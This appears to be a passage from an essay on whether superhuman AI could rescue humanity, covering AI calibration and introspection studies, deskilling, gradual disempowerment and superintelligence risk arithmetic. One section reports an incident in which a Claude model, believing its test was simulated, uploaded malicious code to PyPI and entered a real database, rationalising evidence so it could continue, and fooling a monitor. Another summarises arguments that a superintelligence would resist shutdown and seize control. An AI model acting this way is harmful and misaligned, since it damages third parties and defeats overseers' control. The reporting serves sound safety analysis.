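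Their 2025 paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, uses the indicators to adjust the estimated probability that a particular system is conscious, rather than as a pass-or-fail test. That estimate is only as reliable as the theories behind the indicators. The 2023 report assumed that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which Seth denies. The 2025 paper argues that the method can also accommodate other theories. The draft book *AI and Consciousness* is more pessimistic, arguing that neither experts nor society as a whole know, or will know, whether AI systems are conscious.

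Some of the indicators are also useful abilities. A shared workspace could help the drug adviser combine a patient's kidney results with the dose and the reports of side effects. The ability to tell reliable perceptions from noise, another indicator, could help it spot a faulty heart monitor. Engineers might add such features to make a system more capable, and according to some theories this would also make it more likely to be conscious. But the benefit would come from the features themselves, and nobody has shown that any accompanying experience would improve the advice.

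### Does a model know what it can do?

A drug company can do without an adviser that has feelings, but it badly needs to know how far to trust the advice.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, but less so when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. The team also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. A model trained to do this on trivia could partly predict which mathematics and programming questions it would get right, but the probabilities it gave were poorly calibrated. This matters because people hoping AI will rescue humanity would mostly be asking it about new kinds of problem.

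Models are far more capable now, but their calibration is uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 200 questions to 15 models. Two outscored the human tester on a measure that rewards well-placed confidence, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, so it made about nine times as many mistakes as its confidence implied. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard test and mildly overconfident when the testers buried the relevant evidence.

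Models seem to do worse when they have to predict whether they can finish a whole task. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success before they began command-line tasks, and all of them were overconfident. On one set of tasks, the best calibrated model overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the worst by 38. On a harder set, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their predictions on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

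Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, came closest to testing the kind of problem that would matter in a rescue. In August they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each, then spent almost three weeks working on them. The researchers excluded 13 because they had already been solved or their wording was faulty. For the remaining 87, the average probability was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, or 10%.

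Solving nine open problems is impressive, but the model's probabilities were so poor that it would have scored better by assigning 50% to every problem. The probabilities were still somewhat informative. For a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model would have given the solved one the higher probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more. This is modest evidence, since there were only nine successes and some of the problems had similar solutions.

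An equally overconfident drug adviser could lose a company a lot of money. Suppose a trial costs $100 million and a drug that works is worth $300 million, so a trial is worth running only if the chance of success is above a third. At a 62% chance of success, the company would expect to make about $85 million per trial. At the true rate of 10%, it would lose about $69 million per trial on average. Even if it tested only the drugs with the highest ratings, and 4 in 17 of them worked, it would lose an average of about $29 million on each.

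The company could protect itself by tracking how accurate the adviser's estimates are. If drugs that the adviser rates at 62% succeed only 10% of the time, the company can read "62%" as "10%" and still make sensible decisions. Somebody therefore has to assess the machine's reliability, but the machine does not have to do so itself. However, a track record takes time to build and may not apply to new kinds of problem. For a disease that nobody has treated, or an invention that people can try only once, people might have only the machine's own estimate.

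### Planting a thought

Introspection is harder to test than calibration, because a model that learned from human writing can describe an inner life whether or not the description is true. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) did not accept a model's account of how it wrote a "creative" text as introspection. They did accept a simpler case, in which a model correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, though they presumed that this involved no conscious experience.

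In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025, Jack Lindsey avoided this problem by changing something inside the model and asking whether it noticed. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded them while asking the model about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average for other words. This left a pattern that roughly represented bread. He told the model that researchers might plant a thought in it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

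He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a planted thought, named it correctly, and did so before otherwise mentioning the word. The last condition kept the model from working out the answer by reading its own output. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to notice anything. Planting the patterns also didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

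In another experiment, Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had planted the pattern for "bread" in its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. This suggests that the model used its earlier internal state, as well as the text, to judge whether it had meant the word.

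Lindsey described the ability as highly unreliable and did not claim that the models have experiences. When Claude added that a planted thought felt "overly intense", Lindsey could not check this and warned that such details may be invented.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they report planting 821 concepts in the models. At the best settings, Qwen detected a planted concept in 54% of usable trials and Llama in 32%, but they named the right concept in at most 14% and 13%. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models can detect something unusual without being able to identify it.

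Some of their controls were less encouraging. At many settings, a model with a planted thought was just as likely to say that another model had one as to say that it had one itself. At one of the best settings, Qwen reported a feeling of having hands in 29% of trials, though it reported planted thoughts more often.

Training greatly affects how well models detect changes inside themselves. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B at first detected 10.8% of planted thoughts. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that makes it refuse requests, it detected 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Companies train models to deny having thoughts, which may hide some of this ability.

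Critics doubt that this is introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some subject. Models that had done well on the original test often described this as a planted thought too. When the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt from manipulated activations. They may have been detecting anything unusual, rather than changes to their activations specifically.

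A drug adviser that could report something unusual happening inside it could still be useful, because the company could stop and check before giving anyone another dose. But people may be able to get the same warning without asking the system. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They also trained a simple program to find the answer from the activations. Early in the model's training, the program was right 98% of the time and the model 11%, which is no better than chance. By the end of training, the program reached 99% and the model 90%.

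Doctors could also check the adviser's explanation from outside. If the adviser attributes the lower dose to weak kidneys, they can resubmit the case with healthy kidneys and see whether the dose changes. Introspection would be most valuable where such tests are impractical, for example in a plan with thousands of steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence so far that models have special access to themselves mixed. It describes one model that learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour could. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their answers matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

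### When the simulation was real

Even when a machine is good at its job, its safety can depend on whether it understands its situation. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. It was told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the test environment connected to the internet.

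In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of Python software, so that an imaginary employee would install it. Fifteen real computers installed it instead, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software for threats. The model then used login details leaked by one of them to get into a real company's database. It had repeatedly written in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, and it treated the companies' scanners as part of the exercise.

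Anthropic first attributed the incidents to a mistaken belief, but its later tests suggested a worse problem, biased reasoning. When it showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79% of the pieces to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement after only 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise its situation but rarely did, because, according to Anthropic, it kept interpreting evidence in ways that let it carry on with its task.

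Recognising the situation wasn't enough to stop the model either. Anthropic reran it from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the internet might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the code by that route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the upload in 22% of reruns.

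Claude Opus 4.7 failed in a different way. It correctly identified its target as a real company, but took the name that company shared with the fictional one as permission to attack. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to go ahead. A good self-model therefore has to include what a system is allowed to do as well as where it is.

The same mistakes could occur in medicine. If the company told its drug adviser that it was practising on invented patients, then accidentally connected it to a real hospital, the adviser might dismiss a nurse's urgent message as part of the exercise. Its reasoning might also mislead people who read it. Anthropic found that one of its new automatic monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

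These results have limits. Anthropic was investigating its own models, it used other AI systems to classify much of the models' writing, and its edited reruns couldn't reproduce the original conditions exactly. It also couldn't establish what Mythos 5 "really" believed. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as private and in 13% otherwise, so its statements depended partly on who it expected to read them.

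Some evidence suggests that developers can improve this behaviour. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30%. Simple reminders also helped, but only briefly. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 to leave alone any system not named in its task, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the instruction was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since.

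Better knowledge of the situation has a cost of its own, because models that suspect a test are harder to judge.

### What a helpful machine would need

How much self-knowledge a machine needs depends on how much it does without people. A system that only gives advice, such as tool AI or Scientist AI, can leave much of that knowledge to the people using it, who can record its mistakes and know whether the patients are real. An agent that ran the trial alone would have to know its own limits, its permissions and whether its orders reached real people, and act on that knowledge. Calibration and knowledge of its situation are therefore close to being requirements. Separate safeguards can replace some of this self-knowledge. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

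Introspection is helpful but has not been shown to be necessary. Models already design drugs and prove theorems, although they are bad at reporting what happens inside them. More reliable reports could help people catch errors or hidden aims, if the reports were honest. But the experiments so far have tested whether models can detect changes to their activations, and none has shown that this leads to better drugs or proofs.

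There is no good evidence that phenomenal consciousness makes a machine more useful. It would matter a great deal ethically, because a conscious adviser might suffer, and people might owe it something in return for its work. An unconscious machine that did the same work would avoid that problem, so anyone who hopes for a rescue has reason to hope Seth is right.

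## Whether relying on superhuman machines would itself cause decline

Relying on superhuman machines could do harm even if they were capable, honest about their limits and safe. People might stop learning to do things they no longer had to do, or lose control of institutions that no longer needed them. They might also lose the understanding and purpose that come from solving problems themselves.

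Whether relying on superhuman machines would count as decline depends partly on whether we measure what people can do with the machines or without them. Humanity could solve more problems than ever with its machines but fewer on its own, much as a town that fills in its wells after connecting to a pipeline has more water than before, but only while the pipeline works. The loss would matter if the machines failed, if somebody cut off access to them, or if people could no longer tell when the machines were wrong.

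### Doctors who got used to help

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some doctors now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the AI was used, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

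The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was observational, though, and a lot else changed. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested the heavier workload might explain the result. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that nobody reported how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which can greatly affect what they find.

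Two other findings make a dramatic loss of skill less likely. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before they had it. AI usually helps, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed as well. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients at first, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last figures were statistically indistinguishable.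 Experienced doctors' detection rates hardly changed.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between working with AI and without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may fade once people go back to working alone. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a loss, because the less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and ordinary practice in that time could have hidden it.

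Even if the Polish figures are exactly right, patients might be better off with AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of 8 percentage points. If getting used to AI lowers the detection rate by 6 points whenever it is off, patients still gain on average as long as it is on more than 43% of the time. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors in such trials may already have lost some skill, which would make AI look better than it is. If they had lost all 6 points, the real gain would be only 2, and AI would have to be on more than 75% of the time for patients to gain on average.

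A hospital can easily manage if its own AI fails. The danger is a failure that affects every hospital at once, when no doctor has kept up the skill of working without AI. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to take an inexpensive precaution against a similar problem by having pilots fly by hand more often, so that they could take over if the autopilot failed. Doctors could likewise spend some days working without AI.

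### Learning with a machine that knows the answer

People who never learn a skill are harder to help than people whose skills weaken from lack of practice. Average test scores were falling in several rich countries before chatbots existed, and students can now get a chatbot to do much of their work.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practised mathematics with or without AI. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with only books and notes, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A third group used a version that gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of answers. They scored 127% higher than the books-and-notes group in practice and about the same in the exam.

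Adults show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who let it write the code.

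AI has produced large learning gains in some experiments. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a good class, and in less time. The students were tested straight after the lessons, so the gains may not last.

The game of Go offers longer-term evidence. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, examined 5.8 million moves by professional players over 71 years. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AI surpassed the best humans in 2016. Players also tried more new moves.

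So a machine far better than people at something can make people better at it. But Go professionals still had to play their matches without AI, which gave them a reason to study that most workers would lose. A society that wanted to preserve human skills would need to give people similar reasons, such as exams without AI, and accept somewhat slower work.

### When institutions stop needing people

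People may also find that their skills add little to what a machine can do alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital manager could take this as a reason to train doctors to use AI better, or to employ fewer of them.

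Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that enough decisions to employ fewer people could leave humanity without influence, even if no AI ever seized power. In their account, institutions serve people partly because votes and purchases give people some direct control, and partly because institutions need people to run them. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and an army needs soldiers who are willing to fight. When hardliners tried to take over in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

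Cheaper machines would remove these needs one at a time. A railway with driverless trains can ignore a drivers' strike, and a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages loses one reason to pay for schools. Each replacement would make sense to the people who chose it, and a company or country that held back would fall behind its competitors.

The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed workers would have more money to spend on lobbying, and governments that no longer needed workers' taxes would have less reason to resist it. If machines produced most news and entertainment, they would influence what people thought to ask for.

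Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because their governments can get money without much help from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power. But Norway was already a stable democracy when companies struck oil there in 1969, and it puts the proceeds into a fund for the whole population. Institutions that citizens build beforehand can evidently last even when the government no longer needs their labour.

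Many critics of Kulveit's argument reply that people with safe AI could defend themselves. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had set out the underlying idea in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). People with equally capable and loyal AI could copy any plan a hostile AI might use to gain influence, so they should be able to keep roughly the share of influence they started with. A citizen could ask her AI to look after her savings and warn her if a new law weakened her vote. Pensioners already have influence even though they do little paid work. Governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote.

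This is a good reply for people who own assets. Someone who has only her labour would start with very little once machines could do her job, so keeping her share would not help her. Pensioners' votes count only because officials, judges and police respect election results, and machines may eventually do those jobs too. The reply therefore works best if people secure voting rights and a share of the income from AI while employers and governments still need them. Nobody can say how likely the process is, because no society has ever run without human labour.

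The economist Jakub Growiec expects people to lose control more completely. In a 2026 essay on what a good future with superintelligence would require, he argues that a superintelligence would probably take control because having control makes almost any goal easier to achieve. The change might be so gradual that people would notice too late. A good future would then depend on whether the machine's goals matched humanity's.

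Growiec defines what humanity wants using Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would agree on if they knew more and thought faster. He thinks it probably exists, but that people can never know all of it because they don't know what future technology will make possible. They can only get closer as they learn more. This is an argument against permanently fixing a machine's goals based on what people want today.

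Growiec expects the answer to include as much human control over the universe as possible, with humanity subordinate to nobody. A benevolent machine ruler might give people health, wealth and safety, but they would still be its subjects. It would have to return much of its power to them to give them everything they wanted.

### Answers without understanding

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* reported that the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation mathematicians normally provide.

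Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a protest titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on his blog. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found a new idea. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify it for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. If AI companies treat solutions as test scores and rush to the next problem, that work may never happen. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the statement, likened getting solutions from AI to being dropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

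In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues more practically that nobody can treat mathematics as a service that supplies answers on request, because people who don't understand a subject rarely ask the question that would help them most. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's long published proof of a famous statement called the abc conjecture. Even if the proof is valid, it has had little influence because other mathematicians can't follow it. Cohn finds that current AI is much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which are often full of unnecessary calculations.

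*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains replies by Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and M. Levent Doğan. Nguyen points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and that some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. He adds that finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and that nobody regrets leaving it to satellites. Doğan agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics, but says that universities and journals have rewarded producing papers for decades. He thinks mathematicians should fix their own incentives before blaming machines for being so productive.

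Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, recalls in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but learned a lot about sequences of numbers. He had started with a special case, not knowing that Leonhard Euler had proved it more than 200 years earlier. So a problem can teach people even after someone else has solved it, though it may no longer win them a job or a prize. Tao worries about young mathematicians who may lose years of work to AI, according to Elisabeth Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*.

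For most of the problems a singularity might solve, having a solution matters more than understanding it. Aspirin relieved people's headaches for more than 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it worked. A cure for Alzheimer's disease that no human understood would likewise help patients, provided trials showed it was safe.

Understanding an answer matters more when people can't test it before relying on it. A government can't try out a new constitution or a plan to prevent nuclear war the way doctors can try a drug on a few hundred volunteers. If nobody could follow the machine's reasoning, people would have to take its advice on trust. Better explanations might solve this, and AI may learn to give them, but only if companies reward it for explaining its answers as well as for finding them.

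### A world with nothing left to fix

In *After Math* (2026), Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Chess has become more popular since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later, saying that he could not defeat AI even if he became the best.

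Nick Bostrom considered the same question for the whole of life in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumed that everything goes well, with technology as advanced as it can be and people governing themselves sensibly. Losing their jobs, which Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, would then be the easier problem, since people could spend their time on sport, gardening or their children. Deep redundancy comes when machines make those efforts pointless too, because a pill makes you just as fit as exercise would, or a robot would do more for your child than you could by reading up on parenting.

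Bostrom answers that a good life could rely on other things. People could have far more pleasure and richer experiences, and could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules that make it difficult because she wants to play. Other purposes come from relationships and traditions, and nobody can delegate them. If a man promises his dying father that he will look after the garden himself, a robot can't keep the promise for him. Bostrom thinks such lives could be wonderful, but he accepts that people would have fewer chances to do something important that would not otherwise get done.

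There is some evidence about how people cope when nobody needs their work, though none of it comes from conditions close to those Bostrom imagines. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers did less with their free time. Library borrowing fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging. But the villagers were also poor and worried. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who won large lottery prizes remained more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later. Most winners kept working, however, and lived among people who had jobs.

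A loss of purpose would not be decline in the sense of premise 1, since humanity's problems would be getting solved. It is a reason to doubt that the result would be desirable, but a weak reason to leave serious problems unsolved. Few people, for example, would refuse a cure for childhood leukaemia to preserve cancer researchers' sense of purpose.

### What the public wants

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), and all five found more negative than positive views. It also cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very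 concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These answers can't settle whether humanity needs a singularity. Residents' fears about a chemical plant planned next to their town don't change an engineer's estimate of how likely it is to explode. Similarly, the fact that 73% of people worry about extinction doesn't make its probability 73%, or even high.

But the engineer can't decide for the residents whether the jobs are worth the risk. The public has authority on such questions because it would bear the consequences, and people know better than any expert how much they value their work or their independence. Public opinion also bears on whether a company may go ahead without asking. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would allow development only with strong public support, and these figures suggest that American support for moving quickly is very weak.

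The polls leave some important questions open. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still want superintelligence in 50 years. Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population, and people in countries with few doctors may see the trade-off differently. Most importantly, people who were asked whether AI is moving too fast weren't asked to choose between superintelligence and the decline it might prevent. Their answers could change if they came to believe that the decline was real and that nothing else would stop it.

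## The danger of building compared with the danger of abstaining

Premise 6 is that building superintelligence is less dangerous than going without it. Building it carries a one-off transition risk, while going without it leaves a background risk that accumulates every year. Good changed his mind about this comparison late in life. People who agree on the size of both risks can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about whose deaths to count.

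### The case that building it would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most pessimistic account of the transition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI does well in training, but don't choose its goals and can't tell from those numbers what the AI will pursue once it has new options. They compare this to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people with modern technology use contraception and drink calorie-free soda. A superintelligence's goals could drift just as far from what its developers rewarded.

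Almost any goal would give a superintelligent AI a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to win any conflict because it would be cleverer than its opponents, and they think people wouldn't get a second chance. They want a worldwide ban on developing it.

The Mythos 5 incident, in which a model behaved in ways its developers did not want, is some evidence for the first step. But doom is nearly certain only if every step holds. Developers have some influence over how models behave, as the improvement in newer Claude models suggests. People could also learn from the failures of weaker systems, unless a fast intelligence explosion left them too little time.

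Many AI researchers take the danger seriously without thinking it certain, though knowing how to build AI doesn't make them good at forecasting its effects. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which 37.8% to 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chances that AI and other dangers would each cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

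| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that people fail to align | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural causes together | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he explained the figure for AI as a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, combined with a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. Without AI, his estimates add up to about 9% a century, or roughly 0.1% a year. On these figures, launching superintelligence today would mean accepting a 20% risk at once to remove a 9% risk spread over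 the century.

### If nobody builds it, everyone still dies

Bostrom (2026) replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that everyone will also die if nobody builds superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will be dead within a few decades. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery that might kill the patient but offers the only hope of a long life, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette.

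He takes a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by what happens to people who exist now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence found a way to stop ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that building it kills everyone at once, building raises life expectancy when

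(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The general form is

x < 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0)

Here m0 is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1 in 40, or 2.5%), and m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The terms q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. If life were twice as good afterwards, the threshold would rise to 98.6%.

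Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97% risk. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable, because the simple model ignores how benefits are shared and how people value extra years. He also pointed out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

The threshold depends heavily on what medicine could achieve. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would drop to 33%. Many old people would also die before the treatments reached them, because trials and manufacturing would be slow.

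The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatments. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%. But the other nine would risk death and gain nothing, so a choice that raises the average can still be very bad for most people.

### How long to wait

People could also build superintelligence later, once it was safer. Bostrom models this choice by assuming that safety research reduces the transition risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but at first about 2.5% of the people who might have benefited die in each year of delay. The best time to launch is when these two effects balance.

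If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is more than nine years. The best delay is shortest when safety research is either very fast, because most of the danger soon disappears, or very slow, because waiting gains little.

In Bostrom's model, if the risk is 99% and safety doesn't improve, the best choice is never to launch. If that risk falls by 1% a year, the best delay is about 35 years. So someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism could accept Bostrom's whole method and still oppose building superintelligence now. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares also seem to favour building it eventually, after a long delay and perhaps with help from genetically engineered geniuses.

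Discounting, which means caring less about years further in the future, makes a large difference. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for only about 5% as much as a year now. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 present years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life expectancy is now worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, and the 97% threshold falls to 44%.

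People also dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom models this aversion by valuing each extra year less than the one before, at a rate taken from research in health economics. The table below adds his assumptions one at a time. The delays are his, and the thresholds follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never | Best delay if a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year |
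|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life after success | 97% | 8 months |
| Also discount future years at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years |
| Also make life after success twice as good | 72% | None |
| Also include risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years |

The threshold changes a lot, while the best delay stays short. A short delay can still leave a high risk. With all four assumptions and a starting risk of 50%, people would wait a little over eight years and then launch with about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

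Some people would also want to launch sooner than others. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and future years are not discounted, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

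### Hurrying, then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones. Bostrom expects much faster progress once they can test the actual system, use it to help with the research and correct its faults. Progress would slow again once they had made the easiest improvements.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls by 5% a year for the five years before the system is ready, then at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year. Five years of work beforehand would reduce a 20% risk to about 15%, while the first 16 months of work on the finished system would reduce the same 20% risk to about 10%. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": if people could choose how fast to develop the system, the best plan in this scenario would be to finish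 it as soon as possible, then pause for 16 months.

This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has measured. Anthropic learned a lot by rerunning the Mythos 5 incident with the real model, which is some evidence for such a burst. But a system that kept improving itself might change faster than researchers could study it.

The plan to hurry first and pause later also depends on rivals agreeing to pause. Bostrom says the leading AI company is at most a few months ahead of its rivals, so a company that paused alone for 16 months would lose its lead. Racing against rivals is a poor way to prepare for an agreement to pause with them.

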